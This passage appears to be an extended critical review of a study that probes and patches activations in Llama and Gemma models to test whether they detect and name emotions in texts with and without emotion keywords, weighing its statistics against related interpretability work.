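Even if a word classifier did badly on Set B and the probes passed every control, the probes might still be detecting something other than emotion. Keeman says that rewriting texts into neutral controls removes stakes, violation, threat, loss and moral transgression. The 24 vivid texts lack these too, so a probe that responded to danger, to conflict between people, or simply to unusual events could do well on all of these texts. Keeman correctly argues that whatever separates two groups of texts must track emotion if the groups differ systematically only in emotion, but these texts differ in several ways at once.

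One could reply that detecting human stakes is the same as detecting emotional significance. Many psychologists think that emotions arise from judgements about stakes, such as whether something threatens us or who is to blame. On that view, a stakes detector would be a sensible first step towards recognising an emotion, and would still be interesting to find in a model with one billion parameters. But danger and conflict do occur without anyone feeling much, so it is possible to test whether the probe responds to stakes or to emotion.

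The test needs neutral texts that each contain one of the suspected ingredients:

| Ingredient | Example of a text without emotion |
|---|---|
| Danger | a crew demolishes an empty tower on schedule |
| Conflict | two insurance companies dispute a clause in a contract |
| Unusual event | a meteorite lands in a desert and a sensor records it |
| Telling vocabulary | an antiques dealer catalogues an urn |

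It also needs emotional texts in which very little happens, like the scene with the untouched plate. A panel of readers would rate every text for emotion, danger, conflict and strangeness, and the researcher would check which rating best predicts the score of a probe trained only on Set B. The probe should give the untouched plate a high score and the demolition a low one if it detects emotion, and the reverse if it detects danger.

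*Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes on 220 requests with deliberately misleading surface cues, as part of a study of whether activations show which capabilities a user's request calls for. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified 60% of these requests correctly on all three aspects tested, compared with 36% to 39% for classifiers that saw only the text. A similar margin on the emotion texts would be much stronger evidence than a perfect score on Set B. Anthropic (2026) kept the wording nearly fixed by changing only the dose of Tylenol that a user reports taking, though this varies danger and emotion together.

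### Could a probe detect people in crisis?

Keeman suggests that crisis chatbots could use a probe as a "keyword-independent safety net". Even on a small model, the probe could detect distress that a user avoids naming.

Half of the texts in Set B are emotional, but people in crisis probably send only a small share of the messages that most chatbots receive. AUROC doesn't depend on how common positive cases are, but the number of false alarms per real case does. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 of every 100,000 messages come from people in crisis and that the probe detects all of them.

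| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 11,988 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% |

The true false-alarm rate may be well below 12%, which is the highest rate consistent with the results on the vivid texts. But to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, Keeman would have had to test the probe on about 3,000 neutral texts, instead of 24, and get no false alarms.

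An even bigger problem is that the probe learned to detect emotion in general. Set B includes ecstasy and admiration, so a happy message about a wedding should set off the alarm, which would be correct by the experiment's standard. Real messages also differ from the vignettes, which are long third-person scenes. A person in crisis might write one flat sentence. Keeman says that AIPsy-Affect, which contains the Set B texts, isn't designed for clinical decision support.

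A probe with many false alarms could still be useful as a first filter. If it passed 12% of messages on to a slower, more careful check, that check would process 88% fewer messages. This only works if the probe hardly ever misses someone who needs help, and measuring how often it does would require realistic messages from people in crisis who don't name their feelings.

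## Naming the emotion: the effect of keywords, layer depth and model size

The binary probes only had to tell emotional texts from neutral ones. Keeman trained other probes to choose among the eight emotions, and these did worse without keywords. This drop is the main evidence that naming an emotion depends on keywords in a way that detecting one does not.

### Eight emotions with and without keywords

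At each layer, Keeman trained one linear probe on the 80 texts of Set A and another on the 96 vignettes of Set B, both with five-fold cross-validation. The table shows the AUROC at the best layer.

| Model | Set A | Set B | 95% interval for Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.941 to 0.967 |
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.904 to 0.963 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.972 to 1.003 |
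| Llama-3-8B instruct | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.970 to 0.993 |
| Gemma-2-9B base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.981 to 0.997 |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.975 to 0.998 |

At an AUROC of 0.933, the probe gets about one pair in 15 wrong, for example by giving a rage vignette a higher grief score than a grief vignette. At 0.989, it gets about one pair in 90 wrong. (Keeman gives the chance level as 12.5%, which applies to accuracy and not to AUROC.)

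The drops look small, partly because beating one wrong answer is much easier than beating seven. Suppose the right emotion's score is on average d higher than a wrong one's, and that the scores vary independently in bell curves of width 1. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. An AUROC of 0.933 gives d ≈ 2.1, and with that lead the right emotion outscores all seven others about 74% of the time. An AUROC of 0.989 gives d ≈ 3.2 and an accuracy of about 94%. Real scores won't follow this model exactly, but it suggests that the smallest instruct model loses a lot more than "6.6%" when the keywords go.

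The difference between the sets is statistically significant in 12 of 18 comparisons (six models, each with three kinds of activation). Keeman's tests appear to treat the five folds as independent, although any two training sets share three quarters of their texts, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. For Llama-3-8B base, the interval extends past 1.000, the maximum possible AUROC, so there may be no real drop in that model.

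### Did the missing keywords cause the drop?

The two sets also differ in length, narrator and writer, so the drop isn't due to keywords alone. Set A also seems to be unusually easy. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, probed texts from the same corpus for six emotions. With 2,640 training texts, their best probe on Llama-3.1-8B was right 82% of the time. Keeman's probes were nearly perfect on eight emotions after training on 64 texts at a time, probably because Keeman selected entries with explicit emotion vocabulary, which many entries in the corpus lack. The comparison is therefore between very explicit texts and texts with no keywords.

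Maheswaran and Desarkar also ran a much better controlled test, using a second version of the corpus that masks the emotion words but keeps the source, length and narrator the same. They tried four prompts on instruct models, and the table shows the accuracy at the best layer. Random guessing would score about 17%.

| Prompt | 1B, unmasked | 1B, masked | 8B, unmasked | 8B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
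| The text alone | 71% | 64% | 73% | 67% |
| A short question about the emotion | 79% | 67% | 81% | 73% |
| A longer version of the question | 71% | 65% | 73% | 66% |
| A question with two solved examples | 80% | 70% | 82% | 75% |

Masking the emotion words lowers accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points, which is good evidence from another group that keywords help models name the emotion. The drop is probably larger for texts that did contain an emotion word, since the average includes texts with nothing to mask. But masking also leaves a gap in the sentence, which could account for some of the drop. Rewording the question matters about as much as the keywords do. With the 8B model and unmasked texts, the longer question lowers accuracy from 81% to 73%.

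Keywords matter less than how clearly the text depicts the emotion. Maheswaran and Desarkar used 1,250 scenarios that a language model had written to evoke one of the six emotions in the reader, without any emotion keywords. Accuracy reached 98% in the 8B model and 96% in the 1B model, far higher than on the crowdsourced texts with their keywords left in. Keeman concludes that understanding which emotion is present without keywords "requires scale", but a 1B model does very well here. (These scenarios may also repeat stock phrases, which would make them easy for a word-counting program too.)

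Results also depend on how similar the emotions are. In the ten-emotion study by Bollepally and colleagues, neighbouring emotions were the hardest to separate. Probes trained on one pair at a time told "lonely" from "furious" with 98.8% accuracy, compared with 92.7% for word counts. For "afraid" and "terrified", the probes reached 60.3%, slightly below word counts at 61.4%, where chance is 50%. Keeman's eight emotions include no pair as close as that, so an AUROC of 0.98 on emotions like terror, grief and ecstasy is weak evidence that a model can distinguish worry from dread.

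Finally, Keeman trained the probes on only about ten vignettes per emotion. Bollepally and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 58.7% with 80 examples per emotion to 63.6% with 320. The Set B probes may therefore miss information in the activations, and some of the drop could disappear with more texts. AIPsy-Affect has 24 vignettes per emotion, which would help, but Keeman released it without probing any language models on it.

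### Does naming come later than detection?

According to the two-stage account, naming happens in later layers than detection. On Set A, the best layer for naming ranges from layer 22 of 42 (a normalised depth of 0.52) in Gemma-2-9B instruct to the last layer in Llama-3-8B instruct. In the base version of Llama-3-8B, the best layer is 18 (0.56).

This spread probably means very little, because the scores are at the ceiling. In each fold, Set A has two test texts per emotion and 14 for the other emotions, which makes 28 pairs per emotion, or 1,120 over eight emotions and five folds. The difference between 0.999 and 1.000 is then about one pair. When many layers score nearly 1.000, one pair can determine which layer is the peak.

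Keeman also probed the outputs of the two sublayers separately. The attention output peaked at depths of 0.43 to 0.75 and the feed-forward output at 0.43 to 0.97, which Keeman interprets as attention gathering the emotional information first. But the two ranges begin at the same depth, and this claim has the same problem as before because all these peaks are at the ceiling too.

Keeman also measures the two tasks differently, reporting the first layer at which the probes reach their ceiling for detection, but the layer at which they peak for naming. This makes naming look later, because a probe can come close to its ceiling long before it peaks. Keeman gives both numbers for detection in only one model, Llama-3.2-1B instruct, where the probes reach their ceiling at layer 4 but peak at layer 10. Naming peaks at layer 11 on Set A, one layer after the detection peak.

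Other groups disagree about where emotions are easiest to read:

| Study | Model | Activations used | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bollepally and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | average of all tokens | layer 11 of 28, with similar results from 8 to 17 |
| Zhang and Zhong | Llama-3.2-3B | last token | 50% |
| Zhang and Zhong | Qwen3-4B | last token | 75% |
| Di Palma and colleagues | three Llama models | all tokens combined | layer 0 or 1 |
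| Di Palma and colleagues | three Llama models | last token | layers 4 to 7 |

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, used about 400,000 Reddit-style comments. A language model labeled the comments and also rewrote or invented some of them. The probes were small neural networks that chose among six emotions and "neutral". Zhang and Zhong tested only five depths, so the depth at which accuracy peaked is approximate. In the Llama model, accuracy was already 73.6% a quarter of the way through and rose only to 77.6% at the halfway point. In the Qwen model, it rose from 63.6% a quarter of the way through to 79.8% at the three-quarter point.

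Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, used probes to detect six emotions in tweets. Their best results came from combining the mean, maximum and minimum of the activations over all the tokens. Probes on layer 0 or 1 mostly have access to which words the tweet contains, because the model has hardly begun to relate the words to one another. This works well for classifying tweets, but it isn't evidence that the model works out the emotion so early.

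Maheswaran and Desarkar suspected that much of the disagreement came from the prompts, and tested this on the same tweets. When Llama-3.1-8B received only the tweet, accuracy at the last token peaked at 57% in the early layers and then fell. When the prompt also asked for the emotion, accuracy rose to 81% in the later layers. Their explanation is that a model about to name an emotion has to keep information about it until the end; otherwise, the later layers replace it with whatever helps predict the next word.

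This seems right, and it weakens the argument from depth. Keeman's prompts all ask for an emotion, so information about which emotion is present should build up in the later layers whether or not a separate detection stage came first. A better test would use the same criterion for both tasks, such as the first layer whose score is within 0.01 of the best.

### Training on one set and testing on the other

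A probe that has learned Keeman's writing habits should fail on other people's texts. Keeman tested this by training the eight-way probes on one set of texts and testing them on the other. In the table, each "loss" is how much worse a probe did than one trained and tested on the same kind of text.

| Model | A to B | B to A | Loss on B | Loss on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 0.852 | 0.961 | 0.102 | 0.039 |
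| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 0.809 | 0.924 | 0.124 | 0.075 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 0.927 | 0.947 | 0.061 | 0.053 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 0.925 | 0.950 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
| Gemma-2-9B base | 0.943 | 0.958 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | 0.921 | 0.956 | 0.066 | 0.044 |

These are some of the most convincing results in the paper. Probes trained on long third-person scenes by a single psychologist, Keeman, can identify emotions in short first-person reports by many people with an AUROC of at least 0.924, so Keeman's style can't explain the results. Some words that hint at an emotion may still carry over, since people write "died" in both kinds of text.

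Keeman emphasises that, in every model, probes transfer better from the vignettes (B) to the keyword-rich texts (A) than from A to B. In Llama-3.2-1B instruct, for example, the score is 0.924 from B to A and 0.809 from A to B. Keeman's explanation is that a probe trained on vignettes learns a purer emotion signal, while one trained on keyword-rich texts learns to rely partly on words that the vignettes lack.

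But Set A is also the easier test, so almost any probe would score higher on it. The last two columns of the table adjust for this. After the adjustment, the losses in the two directions differ by at most about 0.02 in the four larger models, and by at most 0.01 in three of them. Only the 1B models still show a clear asymmetry, of about 0.05 to 0.06. This fits Keeman's idea that small models represent keyword-rich and keyword-free emotion less similarly, but the evidence comes from two versions of one model.

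Maheswaran and Desarkar found similar transfer with a different method and without Keeman's vignettes. For each emotion, they computed the differences in activations between texts with that emotion and texts with another, then extracted the main direction of these differences. They tested the directions from the keyword-free scenarios on the masked crowdsourced texts, which came from an unrelated source. The directions from Llama-3.1-8B correctly distinguished a text with the target emotion from one without it 86.5% of the time for surprise and 92.5% to 96.5% of the time for the other five emotions. Directions extracted from the masked texts themselves did about equally well.

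### Do the texts cluster by emotion?

A probe can find an emotion even if it accounts for only a small part of the difference between texts. Keeman therefore also asked what the activations are mainly organised by, using the silhouette score. For each text, a is its average distance to the other texts in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

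which is close to 1 for tight, separate groups and close to 0 when the groups overlap.

| Model | Grouped by emotion | Grouped by set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 0.042 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 0.040 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 0.044 | 0.117 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| Gemma-2-9B base | 0.089 | 0.072 |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | 0.038 | 0.133 |

All the scores are low. In four of the six models, texts cluster more by set than by emotion, and Keeman concludes that the presence of keywords dominates the geometry. However, differences in length and narrator between the sets could produce the same clustering. The comparison also slightly favours the sets, because there are only two of them. Each text has one other set that might happen to be close, compared with seven other groups when the texts are sorted by the eight emotions.

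Instruction tuning has no consistent effect across the three models. Llama-3-8B's representations cluster by set before tuning and by emotion afterwards. Gemma-2-9B shows the opposite change, and Llama-3.2-1B changes little. Keeman acknowledges the Gemma result as an exception but still concludes that instruction tuning "reorganizes existing representations to cluster by emotion", although this happened in only one of the three models.

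Keeman then tested whether vignettes about the same emotion but different topics are more alike than vignettes about different emotions. This permutation test shuffles the emotion labels many times and counts how often the shuffled labels give as large a gap in similarity as the real ones. None of the 48 tests (eight emotions in six models) was significant after correction for the number of tests. Grief came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 in Gemma-2-9B base and 0.006 in Llama-3-8B instruct. If there were no real effect, 48 independent tests would produce two or more results below 0.01 about 8% of the time. Both grief results also come from the same 12 vignettes, though Keeman describes them as a directional signal from two independent models.

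The null result isn't strong evidence against emotion clusters either. By Keeman's estimate, the tests had only a 20% to 40% chance of detecting gaps of the size observed. The measure may also be insensitive. Keeman used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and most similarities were above 0.9 even between different emotions. Bollepally and colleagues found similarities above 0.99 between the average activations for different emotions, because all the descriptions share a large common component. They subtracted the overall average before comparing emotions, and Keeman could do the same.

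Some of Keeman's numbers also differ between tables. The gap in cosine similarity between same-emotion and different-emotion texts is 0.011 in one table and 0.001 in another for Llama-3-8B base, and 0.015 or 0.024 for Gemma-2-9B base. The A-to-B transfer score for Llama-3-8B instruct is either 0.925 or 0.904. For Gemma-2-9B instruct, the gap is slightly negative but its standardised effect size is large and positive. These discrepancies don't reverse a main finding, but they are another reason not to rely on the clustering results, which were already the weakest part of the paper.

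### Base and instruct models

The probe results are more consistent than the clusters. On Set B, the base model scores slightly higher than its instruct version in all three pairs, by 0.002 to 0.021. Pre-training alone is therefore enough for a model to represent which emotion a keyword-free text conveys. The differences are too small to show that instruction tuning does any harm.

Zhang and Zhong compared seven base models with their fine-tuned versions. When the input was the comment alone, fine-tuning lowered probe accuracy in all three Llama models, by 1.8 to 4.1 percentage points, and raised it in all four Qwen models, by 0.2 to 1.3 points. The Llama results on this comparison contradict their claim that fine-tuning sharpens emotional representations. When they added the chat formatting that the fine-tuned models were trained with, all seven fine-tuned models beat their base versions.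 The formatting seems to help at least as much as the fine-tuning.

### Does naming improve with model size?

Keeman reports that removing the keywords lowers the AUROC by 4.6% to 6.6% at 1B parameters but by only 1.1% to 1.9% at 8B and 9B, and concludes that larger models depend less on keywords. Because 8B and 9B are nearly the same size, the study in effect compares small models with medium ones. Both small models are versions of Llama-3.2-1B, so their larger drop could be due to something else about that model, such as its training data, rather than its size. All the models date from 2024.

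Results from other groups suggest a smaller effect. The table shows how accurately probes name emotions in models from the same family.

| Study | Activations and texts | 1B to 2B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zhong | Llama base, last token | 73.5% | 76.1% |
| Zhang and Zhong | Qwen3 base, last token | 73.1% | 75.7% |
| Di Palma and colleagues | Llama instruct, last token | 68.3% | 68.9% |
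| Di Palma and colleagues | Llama instruct, all tokens | 78.8% | 86.9% |
| Maheswaran and Desarkar | Llama instruct, unmasked texts | 80% | 82% |
| Maheswaran and Desarkar | Llama instruct, masked texts | 70% | 75% |

The last two rows are the closest to Keeman's question. With the same few-shot prompt, masking the emotion words lowers the small model's score by 10 points and the larger model's by 7. Keeman predicts a difference in this direction, but with 660 test texts, 3 points could easily be chance. With the longer question, masking lowers the larger model's score slightly more.

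The one large gain in the table may come from longer vectors rather than better understanding. When Di Palma and colleagues combined all the tokens, the best layer was 1 in the small model and 0 in the 8B model. The larger model can't have understood the tweets better by layer 0, because it has barely processed them. But it has 4,096 numbers per token instead of 2,048, which gives a probe more numbers to use. The same could be true of Keeman's larger models. Compressing every model's activations to the same length before training the probes would test this.

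The gain from model size was large on short dialogues, where Maheswaran and Desarkar's probes went from 71% accuracy in the 1B model to 100% in the 8B model. They suggest that a conversation is harder to follow because the speakers can be in different moods. This explanation is plausible, but perfect accuracy on 463 held-out dialogues is surprising enough to need checking.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison like Keeman's for models above 9B, and Keeman leaves open whether the trend continues at 70B and beyond. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reports representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is almost certainly much larger than 9B. However, it uses probes built from synthetic stories, which the researchers caution may favour stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion. *Emergence of Hierarchical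 Emotion Representations in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Okawa et al., 2024) includes a Llama model with 405 billion parameters and finds that larger models organise emotions into more complex hierarchies. It infers these hierarchies from the models' output probabilities, so the result doesn't show how well the activations of a model that size distinguish grief from terror when the text names neither.

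## Swapping activations between texts: what does a patch carry?

Probes show what information a model's activations contain, but testing whether the model uses it requires activation patching. Keeman presents one patching result as causal confirmation that salience detection and emotion categorisation are separate. The experiment builds on earlier patching by Tak and colleagues, whose results also help us judge that conclusion.

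### Where a model settles on an emotion

Tak and colleagues studied ten instruct models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from five model families. They gave each model texts from crowd-enVENT and had it choose among 12 emotions and "neutral". The models matched the writer's own label for at least about 40% of the texts. Human readers match it for only about 50%, because labels like joy, pride and relief overlap.

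They then kept only the texts that the model had labelled correctly, which left at least 2,700 for each model. This makes patching much easier to interpret, because if a text about pride produces the answer "anger" after a patch, the patch must have changed the answer. But the results describe only the clearer cases.

The source and target texts always conveyed different emotions. Tak and colleagues replaced the target's activations at the final position with the source's, in five neighbouring layers at once. They counted a patch as successful only if the model's answer changed to the source's emotion, so a patch from an anger text that changed "joy" to "disgust" was a failure.

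In Llama-3.2-1B, patching the whole residual stream does nothing in the early layers. From about layer 10 of 16, it transfers the source's emotion most of the time. Success in the last layers is almost automatic, so the interesting result is that it reaches its plateau so early. (The exact layer is a little uncertain. Each window of five layers goes by the number of its middle layer, and the last of the five copies overwrites whatever the first four did, so patching "layer 10" is really the same as patching layer 12.)

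When the two sublayers are patched separately, copying the attention output works only around layers 9 to 11, and copying the feed-forward output works only in slightly later layers. All ten models show the same pattern in their middle layers. Tak and colleagues propose that attention in a few middle layers collects emotional information from the text and brings it to the final position, where the feed-forward sublayers process it.

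To check that these layers don't just handle any one-word answer, the researchers changed the question to "What is the first word in the following contexts?" For this task, patching attention worked best in the final layers. This control is useful, but copying a word is very different from interpreting an event. A question about meaning, such as where the event took place, would better test whether the middle layers do anything specific to emotion.

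### Does attention go to the emotional words?

Tak and colleagues also recorded which tokens each attention head in Llama-3.2-1B attends to most from the final position. In the early layers, these are mostly tokens that mark the structure of the prompt. Emotionally important words from the text first stand out in layer 9. In the last few layers, the final position mostly attends to itself.

In the paper on AIPsy-Affect, Keeman objects that this result could come from attention to emotion keywords. That is possible for many of the texts, but not for ones like "A housemate came at me with a knife", which is labeled "fear" and contains no emotion keyword. Analyzing such texts separately would answer the objection.

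By contrast, Keeman's analysis of attention found that in both Set A and Set B, the final position attended most to the marker that opens the prompt, to punctuation, to the word "emotions" in the question, and to "joy" and "sadness" in the solved examples. Keeman concludes that the contents of the residual stream, not attention, explain the difference between detecting and naming an emotion.

This doesn't follow. The final token is the same colon in every prompt, so information about the text can reach it only through attention. Even if the most-attended tokens are identical for both sets, the remaining attention, spread over many words of the text, can carry the emotional information. Keeman also plots how much more attention each head gives to emotion keywords in one set than in the other, and finds differences in layers 6 to 12 of Llama-3.2-1B, which include the layers where Tak and colleagues'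 patches worked.

### Changing who is to blame

Knowing where a model identifies an emotion doesn't explain how it does so. It may use appraisals, which are judgements about a situation that help determine the emotion. According to appraisal theories, as *From Surface to Depth* (2026) summarises them, an emotion depends on how someone evaluates an event in light of their goals, their ability to cope, who is responsible and what they expect to happen.

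The people who wrote the crowd-enVENT texts also rated their events on such appraisals, from 1 to 5. The baker of the strawberry cobbler gave 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other-agency (how far someone else caused the event). The writer attacked by a housemate gave 1 for pleasantness and 5 for other-agency. On average, unpleasant events go with anger when someone else caused them and with guilt when the writer did.

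For each appraisal, Tak and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the activations x:

r = v·x + b

The vector v is then a direction in activation space that stands for the appraisal. Since appraisals are correlated with one another, they removed the part of v that a combination of the other appraisal directions could reproduce. They added what was left, z, to the activations:

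x ← x + β z/‖z‖

β sets the strength of the change, and reversing its sign lowers the appraisal instead of raising it. The table shows the results at layer 9 of Llama-3.2-1B, except for the last two combinations, which are for layers 9 to 11.

| Change to the activations | Answers that became more common |
|---|---|
| More pleasant | joy, pride |
| Less pleasant | sadness, guilt, anger |
| More other-agency | anger |
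| Less other-agency | guilt |
| More pleasant, more other-agency | joy |
| Less pleasant, more other-agency | anger |
| More pleasant, less other-agency | pride, with joy disappearing |
| Less pleasant, less other-agency | guilt and fear, with anger disappearing |

The combinations are the most impressive result, because if z only made the text seem nicer or nastier, it could not separate joy from pride or anger from guilt. Appraisal theory says these distinctions should depend on who caused the event.

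The changes had these effects only in the middle layers. In early layers, strongly raising pleasantness could make joy and pride less common. It had little effect in late layers, where the appraisal directions were nearly at right angles to the emotion directions.

Tak and colleagues caution that appraisals might only be correlated with emotions inside the model, or that the model might work out the emotion first and the appraisals from it. Their probes don't show whether the model works out appraisals before emotions, because both kinds of probe stop improving at about layer 10.

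The answer could also change without the model using pleasantness as a step. In the middle layers, the direction for pleasantness still points partly the same way as the direction for joy, so adding the first also adds some of the second. One could test this by removing the emotion directions from z before adding it. If raising "other-agency" still turned guilt into anger, that would be much better evidence that later layers compute the emotion from the appraisal.

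### From a situation to a named emotion

If models do use appraisals, these would naturally connect detecting emotion with naming it. In the example of the father with the empty college fund, the information that something he cares about has gone badly wrong is enough for a model to detect emotion, but not to identify which one. If his brother took the money, rage is likely. Guilt fits better if the father gambled it away himself, and sadness if a market crash wiped it out. If he hasn't lost the money yet but might, he is probably afraid.

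Detection could therefore depend on one or two appraisals, mainly whether the event matters to someone, while naming needs several more. This would explain why removing keywords hurts naming but leaves detection intact. A model can infer from "furious" that someone is to blame, but without that word it has to infer this from the bank statements. Both tasks could use the same appraisals, with naming using more of them, so this explanation doesn't require a separate detector that passes its output to a later stage.

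Studies of models' answers rather than their activations give this idea some support. *CAREBench* (2026) changed the appraisals of a situation and compared the resulting shifts in models' emotion predictions with those in human annotations. The shifts matched most closely for the event's relevance and for whether it helped or hindered the person's goals. Some models, such as Llama, predicted negative emotions reasonably well but responded less consistently to the changes. So a model can often name the right emotion without relying on appraisals the way people do.

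Judgements about responsibility seem to be harder. In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025), all the models linked emotions to whether an event was good for someone's goals. But Llama 3's ratings of who was accountable did not differ significantly between emotions. The ratings from o3, Gemma and Mistral did differ, though they didn't reliably connect accountability with the right emotions.

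A model that easily judges whether an event is good or bad for someone, but struggles to judge who is responsible, should detect emotion well but sometimes confuse rage with grief. Probes on Keeman's smaller models are better at detecting emotion than at identifying which emotion it is, but Keeman doesn't report which emotions they confuse. However, Tak and colleagues found a direction for other-agency (someone else being responsible) even in a model with one billion parameters, and using it shifted answers between anger and guilt. So the ratings a model gives in words may understate what its activations contain.

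### Patching keyword-rich activations into keyword-free texts

Keeman used the same basic method as Tak and colleagues, copying activations at the final colon, but also copied them between texts from different sets. For example, the activations from "I was furious" can replace those from the vignette about the urn. The table shows the success rate for the residual stream at the best layer in each condition. In the last two columns, the source is from Set A and the target is from Set B.

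| Model | Within Set A | Within Set B | A to B, same emotion | A to B, different emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 75.0% (layer 11) | 44.6% (layer 12) | 87.5% (layer 11) | 100% (layer 9) |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 87.5% (layer 26) | 50.0% (layer 19) | 87.5% (layer 26) | 100% (layer 26) |
| Gemma-2-9B base | 87.5% (layer 38) | 62.5% (layer 26) | 87.5% (layer 26) | 100% (layer 26) |

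The same-emotion condition has 8 pairs of texts, and the different-emotion condition has 17. The chance level is 12.5%. Keeman reports that the pattern is consistent in all six models, with a range of 75% to 87.5% for same-emotion pairs.

Keeman explains the surprising last column by proposing that a patch carries only a signal that the text is emotionally significant, not a particular emotion. If it carried the named emotion, one would expect it to work at least as well when the source and target already agree. On Keeman's interpretation, a patch from a rage text marks the urn vignette as emotional for the later layers, and the model then reads the vignette more accurately and names grief. Detection and naming would then be separate, because a patch can transfer the first without the second.

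### What counts as a success?

If the model output "grief" after activations from a rage text were patched into a grief vignette, Keeman may be right. If it output "rage", the patch transferred the specific emotion, and Keeman's conclusion is backwards.

In the method description and in the caption of the figure showing the 100% results, Keeman defines success as a shift of the model's prediction towards the source emotion, which is rage in this example. But when discussing the same results, Keeman says the model reads the target text correctly, which would mean it predicts grief.

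The phrase "shifts toward" adds a further ambiguity, because it could mean that the answer changes to the source's emotion or only that this emotion becomes more probable. There are therefore three possible measures:

| A patch succeeds if… | What 17 successes out of 17 would mean |
|---|---|
| the answer becomes the source's emotion | the patch carries the named emotion |
| the source's emotion becomes more probable | the patch carries at least some information about which emotion it is |
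| the answer is the target's own emotion | the patch does not replace the target's emotion, and may do nothing at all |

Only the third measure is compatible with Keeman's conclusion, and it contradicts the stated definition. The paper doesn't resolve the conflict, but it names a public code repository, affect-reception, where the lines that score a patch might show which measure was used. Keeman's follow-up paper describes AIPsy-Affect as suitable for patching but reports no new patching results.

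The numbers in the table are evidence against the third measure. For Llama-3-8B instruct, the best layer is 26 both within Set A and from Set A to Set B. Both use source activations from the same kind of text, and within Set A, Keeman evidently counts a patch as successful when it transfers the source's emotion. Under the third measure, a patch at layer 26 would therefore have to replace the target's emotion when the target is a short keyword-rich text, but leave it intact when the target is a vignette.

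The target's emotion also seems unlikely to survive, because patching the residual stream at the final position deletes everything that position has collected about the target. To answer "grief", the last six layers would have to gather the information about the urn and the untouched plate again. In all ten models that Tak and colleagues tested, the answer instead usually followed the source when the patch came after the middle layers.

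The second measure would explain why different-emotion pairs do better, even if there is no salience signal. The model already gives grief a high probability for the urn vignette, so a patch from another grief text can easily lower it a little. Rage starts with a low probability, so a patch from a rage text is almost certain to raise it. If the second measure was used, though, 12.5% would be the wrong baseline, because a patch with random effects would raise the probability about half the time.

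*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) warns that small choices of metric can produce very different results that look equally plausible. Here the choice of metric reverses the conclusion. The patches most likely transferred the emotion category, as they did for Tak and colleagues, but only the scoring code or the individual answers could confirm this.

### Seven out of eight and 17 out of 17

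Even if the third measure is the right one, the evidence for the surprising part of the result would still be very weak. One condition succeeded on 7 of 8 pairs (87.5%) and the other on all 17 (100%), so they differ by a single failure.

With one failure among 25 pairs, and the same risk for every pair, the probability that it falls among the eight same-emotion pairs is

8/25 = 0.32

This is also the p-value from Fisher's exact test, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Even 6 out of 8, the lowest rate Keeman reports for same-emotion pairs, would give a p-value of about 0.09. The result repeats across models, but if they were all tested on the same few pairs, one awkward text could cause a failure in every model.

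Keeman acknowledges that 8 pairs give wide confidence intervals, and reports one of 53% to 98%. It overlaps a lot with the different-emotion interval of 82% to 100%. Both intervals are for the layer with the highest rate, out of 16 to 42 layers depending on the model, which makes the rates look higher than they would at a layer chosen in advance. In Llama-3.2-1B, the two conditions' rates come from different layers.

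The comparison between the sets has a less obvious problem. Keeman's confidence intervals within each set fit a sample of 56 pairs, one for each combination of a source emotion and a different target emotion (8 × 7). One of the within-set rates, 44.6%, is 25 out of 56. The other five are exact eighths (50%, 62.5%, 75% and, twice, 87.5%), which correspond to 28, 35, 42 and 49 pairs, all multiples of seven. If the successes were scattered over the pairs, only about one count in seven would be a multiple of seven.

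Successes in blocks of seven suggest that only one of the two texts determined the outcome. If Keeman used one source text for each emotion, and each patch carried over the model's whole answer, this is what would happen. When the model names the source text correctly, the patch succeeds with all seven targets, and when it doesn't, the patch fails with all seven. A rate of 87.5% would then mean that the model correctly named seven of the eight source texts. (The blocks would also appear if the patches did nothing and success meant naming the target, but that is not the definition Keeman gives.)

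If this explanation is right, patching succeeded less often within Set B mostly because the models named fewer of the vignettes correctly. That fits the probe results but adds little evidence about the mechanism. The effective sample would also be 8 texts, not 56 pairs. For Llama-3-8B instruct, the comparison would be 7 out of 8 against 4 out of 8 (p of about 0.28).

The same-emotion results from Set A to Set B fit too, because one misnamed source text would produce 7 out of 8. The perfect score on the 17 different-emotion pairs fits less well, because if one source in eight is misnamed, 17 randomly chosen pairs would all avoid it only about 10% of the time. Keeman doesn't explain why only 17 of the 56 possible pairs were used, and a rule that excluded some texts could easily account for the score.

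### The conditions that are missing

A better test would count how often the model gives the source's emotion, the target's emotion or something else. Tak and colleagues did almost this for 200 pairs in Llama-3.2-1B, recording whether each patch left the answer unchanged, produced the source's emotion or produced a third emotion. The success rate for attention and feed-forward patches peaked around layer 10. Some of the third emotions were closely related to the source's, which suggests that even a failed patch can carry part of the category.

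Using more kinds of source text would also help. The table shows what a model should output when the target text is a grief vignette with no emotion words.

| Source of the patch | The patch carries only salience | The patch carries the named emotion | The patch has no effect | Did Keeman report it? |
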